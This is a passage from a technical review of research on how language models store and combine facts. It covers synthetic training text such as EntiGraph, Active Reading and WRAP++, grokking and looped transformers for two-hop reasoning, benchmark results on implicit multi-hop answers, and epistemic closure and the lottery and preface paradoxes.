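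Generating text adds arrows. At each step, the program picks a random ordered pair of entities, x and y, and searches for a path from x to y along the original arrows. If it finds one, it adds a direct arrow from x to each later entity on the path, including y. Otherwise, it adds nothing. Accuracy is the share of all ordered pairs that have an arrow.

Take a chain of four entities:

A → B → C → D

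A could be Russ, B his spouse Hay, C the city of Showing, and D the country that Showing is in. Four entities form 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs. The source contains three of them (AB, BC and CD), so accuracy starts at 25%. Following the arrows also connects A to C, B to D and A to D, so six pairs are reachable. No path leads backwards, so accuracy cannot exceed 50%, however much text the program generates.

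At first, nine of the 12 possible draws add nothing, because the pair either has no path or is already linked by a stated arrow. Drawing AC adds AC, and drawing BD adds BD. Drawing AD adds both AD and AC, because C lies on the way. AC therefore has a 2/12 chance of being added at each step, and AD and BD have a 1/12 chance each. After t draws, the expected accuracy is

[3 + (1 − (10/12)ᵗ) + 2 × (1 − (11/12)ᵗ)] / 12

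| Draws | Expected accuracy | Gain from the last 12 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | – |
| 12 | 43.2% | 18.2 points |
| 24 | 47.8% | 4.6 points |
| 36 | 49.3% | 1.4 points |

For graphs in general, Yang and colleagues derive an approximation of the same form:

Accuracy after t draws ≈ p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here p is the share of pairs that the source states, and C is the share that generation can add. Group k contains a proportion μ(k) of the missing links, and aₖ is the chance that a single draw adds a given link from that group. In the chain, p and C are both 0.25. AC makes up one third of the missing links and has aₖ = 2/12, while AD and BD make up the other two thirds and each have aₖ = 1/12.

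Each term (1 − aₖ)ᵗ shrinks exponentially at its own rate, so the curve is a mixture of exponentials. Returns diminish partly because more and more draws repeat links already in the training text, and partly because the remaining links tend to be harder to add. A link that lies on many paths, like AC, gets added early, while one at the far end of a long path may not be added until the program draws that exact pair. In a large graph, accuracy first grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, then roughly with its logarithm, and finally levels off.

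The ceiling depends on how densely the source connects its entities. Suppose an average of λ arrows lead out of each entity, placed at random. In a very large graph, the share of reachable pairs is then

C = (1 − ρ)²

where ρ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1)). This ρ is the chance that the arrows leading out of an entity soon come to a dead end. The square appears because the first entity must lead to a large part of the graph and the second must be reachable from a large part of it. With λ at 1.5, 2 and 3, the ceiling works out at about 34%, 63% and 88%. If a corpus mentions most of its entities in isolation, then generating more text can do little to connect them.

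The formula closely fits the measured accuracy of the trained Llama model up to 455 million tokens. This is only modest support for the explanation, because a formula with so many adjustable values can fit most curves that rise quickly and then slow down. The mathematical model behind the formula is also heavily simplified. It leaves out the damage done by training on the raw articles, and it makes "Hay is married to Russ" impossible to derive from "Russ is married to Hay", although a text about the pair could easily state both.

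In this model, the trained network never infers anything. Whatever wrote the text has already combined the facts, and every gain comes from storing the consequences. The close fit doesn't prove that Llama works this way, since a network that combined some facts for itself might produce a similar curve. But it does show that stored consequences can explain EntiGraph's results without latent composition.

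### Letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph uses the same procedure for every document. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) instead have a model propose strategies for studying each document, then apply them one by one. For a historical text, it might put the events on a timeline. For other documents, it might write quiz questions, draw an analogy or connect a new fact to something already known about a person. In a second version, the prompt also describes the upcoming test, such as a trivia competition, and the model generates likely questions before it chooses its strategies.

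For each method, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of generated text, mixed with some ordinary pretraining text. One test, SimpleWikiQA, has 3,449 questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia. The other, FinanceBench, has questions about companies' financial filings, and some of the questions require calculation or logical reasoning.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, looking up information | FinanceBench, all questions |
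|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, prompt describing the test | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
| No training, document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

These results fill a gap in the QuALITY experiment, because here the paraphrases had as many words as the other kinds of text. The benefit of paraphrases levelled off early. Question-answer pairs did well at first and then levelled off too, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words.

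With the general prompt, Active Reading gave almost the full benefit of having the document in the prompt on SimpleWikiQA, where most questions need a single fact. On FinanceBench, it gave 77% of that benefit on questions that involve looking up information and 54% across all questions. Lin and colleagues conclude that having the document in the prompt still works better when a question needs additional reasoning. Compared with having the document in the prompt, the hypernetwork CLIK also did worse on most tests that needed several facts.

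Lin and colleagues also had a larger model judge whether each of 100 SimpleWikiQA questions could be answered from the text generated from its source document. With about 75 generated texts per document, most questions could be answered, whichever method had produced the texts. Question-answer pairs covered the most answers, but training on them led to lower scores than training on Active Reading texts. The difference in scores therefore doesn't come mainly from which facts the texts include. Lin and colleagues think it comes from variety, since the Active Reading texts about a document resembled one another less than the paraphrases or question-answer pairs did.

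The models had usually trained on text that contained the answer, so a right answer is evidence of recall rather than inference. Varied wording may help a model recall a stored fact much more than it helps the model combine two facts.

Lin and colleagues did not compare Active Reading directly with EntiGraph because Yang and colleagues had already found that EntiGraph scored lower than training on question-answer pairs, though it generalized better to other tasks. Active Reading often produced strategies similar to EntiGraph's on its own, including concept maps.

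The two methods also differ in which model writes the best training text. EntiGraph worked better with GPT-4 Turbo than with a small Llama model. In Active Reading, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on its own text and 62.3% after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model also did better with its own text, at 77.1% compared with 71.5%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more easily from text close to what it already understands. A stronger model may still help when writing the text requires difficult inferences.

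### When the corpus grows

A method that works on a few hundred documents may not work on millions. Lin and colleagues added generated text about other Wikipedia articles to the training data, increasing the number of documents to four times and then 16 times the original. Accuracy on the original questions fell substantially, although the larger set was less than 2% of Wikipedia.

The failures looked like interference between facts. When asked who had received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one of the weaker models answered Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in a different year. Raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in a much larger amount of ordinary pretraining text restored the scores, even though the model trained on the target documents for the same number of steps. Lin and colleagues don't know why the unrelated text helped.

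With these changes, they applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens from 6 million articles. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, up from 7.3% before training. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%. On questions about better-known facts, WikiExpert gained only two to four points and remained well behind the larger model.

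### Facts in different documents

Active Reading, like EntiGraph, mostly works on one document at a time. Generating text about every pair of documents would be infeasible for a large corpus, since 6 million articles form about 18 trillion pairs.

*WRAP++* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses hyperlinks to choose the pairs. Two Wikipedia pages form a pair if they link to each other, or if one links to the other and both link to a third page. A model reads the two pages and writes questions that require information from both, with the chain of facts written out before each answer. It must not refer to the source, for example as "Passage A", so that the text reads as general knowledge.

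In their example, the composer Hans Zimmer left the film *Tenet* to write the music for *Dune*, which won him his second Oscar. Ludwig Göransson replaced him on *Tenet* and later won his second Oscar for *Oppenheimer*. A text based on a single page might cover only one composer's part in these events.

Zhou and colleagues got far more material from linked pages than from single pages, so the training sets differ greatly in size. They trained two OLMo models on each set and tested them on SimpleQA. The score is the share of questions a model answered correctly at least once in 128 attempts.

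| Training text | Tokens | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8% | 42.4% |
| Questions from single pages | 5.4 billion | 39.6% | 44.4% |
| More exhaustive questions from single pages | 17.4 billion | 43.7% | 47.9% |
| Questions from linked pages | 82.7 billion | 49.1% | 54.0% |

Much of the difference comes from the amount of text. When Zhou and colleagues limited the smaller model to about 8 billion tokens, training on questions from linked pages gave a score of 45.1%, only 2.5 points more than training on the exhaustive questions from single pages. Questions from randomly paired pages gave 43.5%, although the model that wrote them often invented connections. Having a larger model write the questions raised the score to 47.7%, a bigger gain than came from using linked pages instead of random ones.

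Placing two linked pages side by side, without generating any questions, brought the score to only 35.4%, so the model learned little from seeing related facts together until another model had written out how they connect. Placing the source pages before the generated questions also gave a low score, 38.9%. Park and colleagues had found contextual shadowing with invented news, and this result extends it to real encyclopedia pages and to training on billions of tokens.

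However, SimpleQA tests single facts, so the experiment doesn't show that models became better at combining information from two pages. Zhou and colleagues argue that additional connections give a model more ways to reach the same fact. That could be useful, but allowing 128 attempts is a very lenient standard. If the answer is a year, a model that has learned the approximate period could well guess it by chance.

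Yang describes another way to use related documents, called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. It first finds pairs of similar documents in the pretraining corpus, such as a research paper and a program that implements it, and trains a model to write the second document given the first. The model then writes new documents based on those in the same corpus, and these are added to the training data. The method doesn't need hyperlinks or a stronger model.

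Yang compared this with repeating the original documents and with training on 20 times as many distinct documents. The generated documents gave 43% of the benefit of the additional real documents in a 3-billion-parameter model and 58% in a 6-billion-parameter one. These averages over general question-answering tests show that relations between documents are useful for training, but not that a model has learned what follows from any particular pair. The model also sees only one existing document when it writes a new one, so the method doesn't bring two specific facts together as a prompt containing both pages does.

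### Direct answers after training on connections

The tests of EntiGraph, Active Reading and WRAP++ don't show how such training affects direct answers to two-hop questions. The closest evidence comes from small models that Karmim and colleagues trained on biographies of invented people.

Every biography appeared in several wordings and sentence orders, the kind of variety that paraphrasing provides. Yet the models almost never correctly answered two-hop questions about people who appeared only in biographies, so paraphrases alone gave them almost no ability to combine facts.

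The format of the combined statements should matter for methods like EntiGraph. Karmim and colleagues found that direct answers improved only with statements that left out the bridge entity, although they had thought that naming it might make the missing step easier for the network to retrieve.

Text that explains how two things relate usually names the bridge between them. A passage about Russ and Showing would probably say that Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing, and WRAP++ explicitly requires its passages to include the chain of facts. Training on such passages may prepare a model well to reason in a chain of thought but do little to improve its direct answers. Large pretrained models may behave differently, especially when they already know the bridge entity well. A developer who needs direct answers could add statements such as "Russ's spouse was born in Showing", but the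 model could then recall the stored consequence instead of deriving it.

EntiGraph would make it fairly easy to test for more than recall, because the researchers choose which entities each text is about. They could withhold some pairs of entities, along with every triplet containing them, and check whether the remaining text still states any conclusions about those pairs. They could then ask the model direct questions about the withheld pairs and compare its accuracy with its accuracy on pairs the text covered. If the graph model is right about training, accuracy on the withheld pairs should be no higher than before training.

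## Can a model learn to combine facts in one pass instead of storing each conclusion?

Text about how facts connect could also teach a model to combine other facts by itself, if it gives the model enough practice. A developer could then add a new fact as a single sentence, without writing out what follows from it. Small networks trained from scratch can learn to combine facts this way in a single pass through their layers, but only within limits.

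### Training far past memorization

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random links to others, for a total of 40,000 facts. They set 2,000 of these aside and derived two-hop conclusions from the other 38,000. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 single facts and a random selection of the conclusions. Each conclusion was a row of symbols, equivalent to "Russ, spouse, birthplace: Showing".

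Here, a practised fact is one of the 38,000 that the researchers also used in two-hop conclusions, and an unpractised fact is one that appeared in training only on its own.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned over 99% of its training text, including the conclusions. Until then, it never correctly answered more than 9.2% of the held-out two-hop questions about practised facts. With further training, its accuracy on these questions approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed generalization known as grokking. Its accuracy on two-hop questions about unpractised facts was still zero after two million steps.

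The network generalized faster when the training text had more two-hop conclusions for each practised fact. With 7.2 conclusions per fact, it needed the long training just described, but with 18 it reached 96.7% before it had finished memorizing. Adding entities and facts at the same ratio made no difference, and larger networks followed the same pattern in fewer steps.

Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing how much the network has to store under each solution. To memorize its training text, it must store every individual fact and every conclusion. To compose facts, it must store the individual facts in its lower layers, where it looks up the first step, and store again in its upper layers any fact it uses as a second step. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights during training, which favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay made the network generalize sooner,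 as this explanation predicts.

We can apply the same count to the 450 couples whose two-hop answers Balesni and colleagues included in their training data.

| Training text | Practised facts | Conclusions | Items stored by memorizing | Items stored by composing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random facts, 7.2 conclusions each | 38,000 | 273,600 | 311,600 | At most 76,000 |
| Couples and birthplaces | 900 | 450 | 1,350 | 1,350 |

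Composing facts saves a lot of storage with the random facts but none with the couples. Each birthplace in the couples data belonged to only one conclusion, so storing a second copy of the birthplace takes as much room as storing the conclusion. This may be one reason practice on these couples didn't help the models with other couples. The comparison is only suggestive, since large pretrained models may not behave like a small network trained from scratch.

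Practice on this scale requires a lot of training text. The 38,000 practised facts have about 722,000 two-hop conclusions, so a ratio of 7.2 conclusions per fact means writing out 38% of them, and a ratio of 18 means writing out 95%. The network learns to infer the rest, but only for facts that have many of their consequences in the training text.

The network did better at comparisons, such as which of two people is older. After long training, it could compare people even when their ages had appeared only as single facts. Wang and colleagues found that it looks up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. It can't look up both facts at the same time for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, because it has to find Hay before it can look up where Hay was born.

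In a harder version, the training text gave no ages for some people, only comparisons with people whose ages it did give. The network compared two such people correctly 99.3% of the time, when guessing would score 33.3%. It could also state most of the missing ages, which it had worked out from the comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, scored between 11% and 37% with the relevant facts in their prompts.

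### Only the second fact needs practice

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats the composition experiment with 7.2 conclusions per fact and scores questions separately by which of their two facts the network has practised.

| First fact (Russ's spouse) | Second fact (Hay's birthplace) | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% |
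| Practised | Unpractised | Near zero |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near zero |

If the network hasn't practised the first fact, it takes longer to succeed. If it hasn't practised the second fact, it fails even after 3.5 million steps, which took 11 days on four processors.

For example, given the question "Russ, spouse, birthplace", the network's lower layers look up Russ's spouse, Hay, at the word "spouse". By layer 5 of eight, the internal state at that position represents Hay. At the word "birthplace", the upper layers read that state, look up where Hay was born and produce "Showing".

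When the network trains on the single fact "Hay, birthplace: Showing", "Hay" is already in the input, so the lower layers can find Showing by themselves and the upper layers only have to turn that answer into output. Repeating this fact alone therefore never trains the upper layers to get from Hay to Showing. Only two-hop examples in which Hay's birthplace is the second fact do that.

The model has less trouble when the fact it hasn't practised is Russ's marriage, because its lower layers look up that fact the same way whether or not another step follows.

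### Evidence from inside the network

This explanation requires the network to represent Hay in much the same way whichever fact led to him. To test this, the researchers took the internal state for Hay produced by another fact, such as who founded some company, and substituted it for the state produced by the fact about Russ's marriage. If the network still answers "Showing", the two states are interchangeable.

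Early in training, the substitution usually failed. It began to work with states from practised facts at about the time the network learned to answer questions about two practised facts. Later, it began to work with states from unpractised facts, and accuracy rose on questions whose first fact was unpractised. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the network wasn't ignoring that position.

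They also measured how much computation the upper layers do. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the network's final state almost perfectly from its state at layer 5, which suggests that the upper layers were only passing on an answer. For two-hop questions, the formula was much less accurate at that layer because the network still had to bring in information about Hay.

Finally, they stopped the upper layers from reading the earlier position, where the network holds its information about Hay. This barely affected answers about single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero. Blocking the lower layers had the opposite effect. Together with the linear test, these results are good evidence for the explanation, at least in an eight-layer network that reads symbols instead of sentences. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether pretrained models divide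 the steps between their layers so neatly.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three pretrained models with between one and two billion weights on 20 two-hop questions about famous people, places and works. The models could recall nearly all of the single facts, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the questions correctly. They typically erred by giving the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This could happen if the upper layers treat the entity they receive as a finished answer, though there may be other causes.

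### Giving the upper layers the facts they need

If the upper layers lack practice with a fact, they can be trained on it directly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* starts from the fully trained network and collects its internal states for every entity and relation. For each unpractised fact, it feeds the matching pair of states into layer 6 and trains the remaining layers to produce the answer. For Hay's birthplace, the input would be the states for "Hay" and "birthplace", and the target would be "Showing".

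The remedy used no new two-hop examples and took less than an hour. The researchers report substantial improvement on both kinds of question that the network had failed, but they plot the scores without listing them. The remedy is limited for new knowledge because they collected the states from two-hop training examples, so a person who had never been a bridge entity in one would have no state to collect.

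The other remedy is a looped network, which runs the same layers more than once. The researchers effectively ran four layers twice by giving layers 5 to 8 the same weights as layers 1 to 4. The network can then look up Hay on the first run and Hay's birthplace on the second, using a single stored copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues had already tried this in 2024 and found that their network could learn to combine unpractised facts, although much more slowly than practised ones.

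The table shows the looped networks' accuracy for two transformer designs. The real facts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

| Facts and network design | Both facts practised | Only the second | Only the first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, GPT-style | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Invented, Llama-style | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| Real, GPT-style | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
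| Real, Llama-style | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The last two columns matter most because the standard network scored close to zero there. An appendix gives lower scores for the shared-weight network on invented facts, about 80% when only the second fact is practised and 60% when neither is. Depth may explain some of the difference. In a separate comparison, deeper looped networks combined unpractised facts better, and one with four layers scored around 10% when neither fact was practised.

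The loop seems to work by making the network represent Hay the same way whether it is an answer or the subject of a question. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They compared the state for the bridge entity at layer 5 of a two-hop question with its state at layer 1 when its name is in the input. The similarity was about 0 in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped one. The standard network's result is what we would expect from the proof in *Feature Resemblance*.

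The researchers also tried to get the same effect without shared weights, by training the upper layers on single facts in the form they have when they enter the network. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was unpractised, but reached only 4% when both facts were. When only the first was unpractised, accuracy fell from over 80% to 6%, so the extra training had damaged an ability the network already had. Training the two halves of the network separately repaired only some of this damage.

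Even a looped network does worse than a model that writes out its reasoning. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that Yao and colleagues had earlier trained a model to write out the intermediate step on the same kind of invented data, and that it reached nearly 100% accuracy on pairs of unpractised facts.

The test is also easier than it looks. The researchers set aside 5% of the facts, so on average only one of the 20 facts about each entity was unpractised. The network had therefore usually been trained on many questions that used Hay as the bridge entity, each about one of Hay's other facts. A model that had just been taught about a new person would have none of that practice, and the standard models that Karmim and colleagues trained almost never answered two-hop questions about such people correctly.

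Other changes to network design have been less successful. *Physics of Language Models* tested several ways of combining standard attention with recurrent layers, which carry information forward through the text rather than running the same layers again. None of these models could reliably answer the paper's simple two-hop question about birth years, even when the facts were in the prompt.

### Changing the training text instead of the network

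A standard network can also learn to combine unpractised facts if the training text presents them in the right form. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, added a second version of each single fact to the training text. In this version, a placeholder symbol moves the relation to the position it would have as the second step of a two-hop question. "Birthplace" then appears where it does in "Russ, spouse, birthplace", but the example contains only Hay's birthplace and does not mention Russ.

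With these additions, an eight-layer network eventually answered all the two-hop questions about unpractised facts, compared with almost none without them. Removing parts of the training text showed what the method depends on:

- When only the unpractised facts had the additional version, the network failed on them.
- When all the practised facts but only some of the unpractised ones had it, the network succeeded partially.
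- When the training text had no two-hop examples, the network couldn't answer two-hop questions about any facts.

It isn't obvious why the placeholder helps, because the lower layers could presumably still find Showing before the upper layers have to do anything. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format links the two groups of facts. In their explanation, the network learns from two-hop examples how to use practised facts in a second step, and then treats other facts in that format the same way.

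This would require much less text than writing out consequences, since each new fact needs one additional line however many conclusions it supports. But the main experiment used only 200 entities with 20 facts each, and the training text contained about two-thirds of the possible two-hop conclusions from practised facts. In a larger version, giving the placeholder format to only some of the unpractised facts didn't help at all. Real sentences also don't have fixed positions, so the method would need some equivalent of them for ordinary text.

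*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* proposed training a network to map each bridge entity to itself. Venuto and Venuto also tried this, but without two-hop examples it didn't produce any composition in their more complex data.

In all these experiments, the unpractised facts were in the training text from the beginning. The experiments therefore don't test whether a model that has learned to combine facts would also combine facts added later, as updating a model requires. They also don't settle what happens when questions require combining more facts. Karmim and colleagues cite a finding that the amount of training text a model needs to answer such questions directly grows exponentially with the number of facts it must combine.

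### Real facts have too few connections

Networks need many two-hop conclusions per fact in their training data before they start to combine facts themselves, and ordinary collections of facts contain too few. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) estimates that 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions built from Wikipedia, has about 0.5 conclusions per fact. In earlier experiments, networks needed at least 3.6 to generalize even slowly.

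The shortage comes from how the facts connect. Abramov and colleagues prove that when facts link entities at random, the number of two-hop conclusions per fact can't exceed the average number of facts per entity. Invented data can have 20 facts per entity, but in real collections many people and places appear only once or twice.

The Wikidata test in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* avoids this problem by using an unusually dense part of the database. The researchers picked the 100 best-connected people and added everything linked to them, which gave about 16,000 facts about 15,000 entities. That is only about one fact per entity, but so many links meet at a few famous people that the facts yielded up to 9.6 conclusions each. The researchers also capped any single answer at 20% of the questions about each pair of relations, so always guessing the most common answer would score no higher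 than that.

The looped network scored 66% when combining two unpractised real facts, well above guessing. This shows that the method works with real relations and natural-language questions, but only for a small collection of facts centred on a few people. The researchers don't report a standard network's score on the same data, so it isn't clear how much of the 66% comes from the loop.

Abramov and colleagues added connections between facts to training data for questions that chain facts together. They used a language model to expand 200 facts and 100 conclusions to 800 facts and 5,000 conclusions, which raised the number of conclusions per fact from 0.5 to 6.25. They then trained a small GPT-2-style network from scratch on the expanded data. Some of the added facts were false, but they argue that this can even help, because it makes the network rely on the structure of the relations.

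| Type of question | Practised facts | Unpractised facts | Unpractised facts, without the added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two facts | 100% | 96% | 59% |
| Chaining facts together | 93% | 7% | 3% |

The paper's headline result of 95% to 100% accuracy applies only to comparisons, such as whether the Louvre and a park in Avignon are in the same country, where a network can look up both facts at the same time. When the network had to chain facts it had not practised, the added text made almost no difference, as in the experiments with invented entities. Even the 93% result is weak evidence about adding knowledge, because it required more than six written-out conclusions for every fact.

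Abramov and colleagues suggest that pretrained models might need less training to start combining facts, since they have already learned a lot about language and relations. That seems plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

### Turning written reasoning into direct answers

Pretrained models can already combine many facts in a chain of thought, so another approach is to train them to do this without writing out the reasoning. Veselka (2026) reviews earlier attempts in *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding*. Some train the model to predict the reasoning behind an answer as an additional task. Others train it to put the reasoning after the answer, so that in use it can stop once it has answered. Others train the model's internal states to carry the information that written reasoning would have contained.

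These methods improved direct answers in models with up to 11 billion weights, mostly on fairly simple tasks such as multi-digit multiplication. Veselka points out that the improvements don't show whether the models go through the steps internally when they answer or just learned more from training text that contained explanations.

Experiments with new facts are less encouraging. In the spouse experiment, training on written reasoning didn't improve the models' direct answers about other couples. When Lampinen and colleagues taught a model an invented operation on formulas, putting the explanation after the answer didn't help either.

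Veselka's own method starts by fine-tuning a model to write out the relevant evidence from a long document before answering. It then applies only part of the resulting weight change:

merged weights = original weights + α × (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

With α at 0.5, a Mistral model wrote out its reasoning for 77% of questions and used 1,637 tokens on average. With α at 0.25, it stopped writing out its reasoning and averaged 132 tokens, but kept the improvement in accuracy. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights improved by 2.9 points to 58.3% on a test of questions about long documents.

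In training, a marker in the prompt signaled when the model should reason. Removing it from the test prompt lowered accuracy by 3.8 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Mistral, even though neither model wrote out its reasoning. Veselka takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning internally. But 95% of the training examples contained the marker, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt. The documents were also in the prompt throughout, so the method may have taught the models to find evidence in a long text, which doesn't help a model combine facts from its weights.

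*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains a model to use intermediate internal states instead of written steps, and tests it on facts stored in its weights. On two-hop questions about facts from the fine-tuning text, the model was about as accurate as with a chain of thought, and answered faster. It beat other methods without written reasoning by more than 20%. The result is promising, but a model with these added states does more than one ordinary pass. Judging whether it could use an entirely new fact would also require separate scores for facts that never appeared in a two-hop training example.

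### Direct answers from current models

Large models have trained on far more text than any of these networks, with many more connections between facts, so they might have learned to combine facts without special training. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% accuracy on two-hop questions suggests that they have learned this to some extent, but the model may have stored some of those answers during training instead of combining facts to reach them.

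Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tried to distinguish combining facts from recalling a stored conclusion. They built chains of up to six real facts from Wikidata, with questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", and counted a chain only if the model correctly answered a question about each fact on its own. They excluded chains in which Wikidata directly linked any two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain, or in which an earlier entity's name contained a later one. The models answered with reasoning switched off.

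On questions that combined two facts, the large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered between 37% and 64% correctly from memory. Because they knew each individual fact, these figures correspond to compositionality gaps of 36% to 63%. With four or more facts, no model got more than 12% right. Accuracy fell more steeply than it would if each added step were equally difficult, since a model that made 64% of single connections would then make all three connections in a four-fact chain about 26% of the time.

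The same models did much better with the facts in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations. All three models answered every two-fact question correctly and at least 94% of the three-fact questions. Kimi got 81% right with four facts, but only 29% with six. The models can therefore combine several facts in one pass, and much of their difficulty with two or three facts comes from using facts stored in their weights.

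How well a model does with facts in the prompt depends on the task, though. In another test, the prompt listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The models nearly always named a direct neighbour of a given point, but they named a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. A question about the director of *Jaws* specifies which relation to follow at each step, whereas in the random network the model has to explore several links and exclude points linked directly to the starting point.

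The scores from memory may overstate how much the models compose. Wikidata has no direct link between *Jaws* and 1946, the year Steven Spielberg was born, but a web page about the film could easily mention both. Yang and colleagues searched for such pages for their questions, but Detkov and colleagues didn't. Yu and colleagues note that success on Yang and colleagues' stricter test varied dramatically with the type of bridge entity, even when models knew the single facts. An average score can therefore hide that a model composes well through some types and hardly at all through others.

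Having facts in the weights still helped when the prompt also contained them. When Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt under their real names, the three models correctly answered between 36% and 71% of the six-fact questions. They scored between 4% and 29% with invented names in the prompt, and between 2% and 6% from memory alone. Some of the improvement may come from the names being familiar, or from the model remembering a link that lets it skip a step. But the results give developers a reason to include documents in the prompt even after training a model on them, at least for questions that need a long chain of facts.

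## Which consequences should a model accept, and what if the generated ones are wrong?

Training a model on the consequences of a fact makes sense only if the model ought to accept them. The corresponding principle for people is epistemic closure, which holds that if you know a fact and believe something else because the fact implies it, you know that too. Alspector-Kelly describes this as the default view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemic Closure*. But it has persistent critics, and some of their objections also apply to training.

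### Conclusions from uncertain premises

A consequence of a single premise is at least as probable as the premise, because it is true whenever the premise is. If the probability that Hay was born in Showing is 0.95, the probability that he was born outside Paris is at least 0.95.

A conclusion from several premises can be less probable than any of them. If ten independent premises each have a probability of 0.95, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With 14 premises it falls below one half. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, so these figures are lower bounds on its probability. For two premises the bound is 0.90, so this hardly affects two-hop questions, but it matters for conclusions that draw on a large collection of documents.

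Taken literally, Akyürek and colleagues' definition of closure covers only what follows from a single statement. This avoids the problem, but it also doesn't require a model to know where Russ's spouse was born, because that conclusion needs two premises.

The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961, shows that a large set of individually probable premises can imply a false conclusion. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Anyone who accepts every statement with a probability above 0.99 will therefore accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

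David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) is closer to the situation of a model trained on a corpus. Someone who writes a book and checks it carefully believes each claim in it, but also believes that the book probably contains a mistake. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5%.

One response keeps closure for single premises and gives it up for several. Alspector-Kelly points out that this oddly allows someone to know P and know Q without knowing "P and Q". Others keep closure and deny that a high probability is enough to justify a belief. Martin Smith holds that a belief is justified if its being false would call for an explanation. A winning ticket needs no explanation, but a false claim in a carefully checked book does, so the author can believe the whole book. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind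 the lottery and preface paradoxes*, instead allows that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and treats joining beliefs as a "lossy" rule.

A training method doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it can assign probabilities to statements instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Giving each ticket a 0.999 probability of losing is consistent with giving zero probability to all of them losing. Deductive closure training labels each statement true or false, but Akyürek and colleagues mention a probabilistic version, which they didn't test. It would compute each statement's marginal probability, meaning its overall probability across all the consistent ways of labelling the set.

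In the earlier example, the seed has a probability of 0.95, the implication 0.4 and the contradiction 0.3. The only consistent labelling with a true seed scores 0.266, and the four with a false seed add up to 0.05. Each statement's marginal probability is the summed score of the labellings in which it is true, divided by the total of 0.316.

| Statement | Model's own estimate | Label | Marginal probability |
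|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.95 | True | 0.84 |
| Implication | 0.40 | True | 0.91 |
| Contradiction | 0.30 | False | 0.05 |

The seed becomes less probable because the model doubted its implication. The implication ends up more probable than the seed, as it should.

It is less obvious how to train on a probability of 0.91. Giving the implication a weight of 0.91 in the training penalty would only make the model learn it slightly more slowly. For a task that asks whether a claim is true, the target probabilities of "true" and "false" could be 0.91 and 0.09. But Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a model can also express uncertainty in words. It might give an answer a probability of 80%, or it might always write the answer followed by "I am 80% sure". Training that changes one of these may leave the other unchanged.

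*It's All Training* (2026) expresses the uncertainty in words and symbols. It trains small models from scratch on almost 80 billion generated tokens, mostly based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The text includes written reasoning with symbols for how certain a statement is. In the part that teaches facts, 20% of the examples teach the model to respond with a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model that sees only confident answers learns to answer everything. Removing the written reasoning lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by 9.1 points but barely changed its recall of facts. This doesn't show that the symbols helped, since the rest of the reasoning was removed too.

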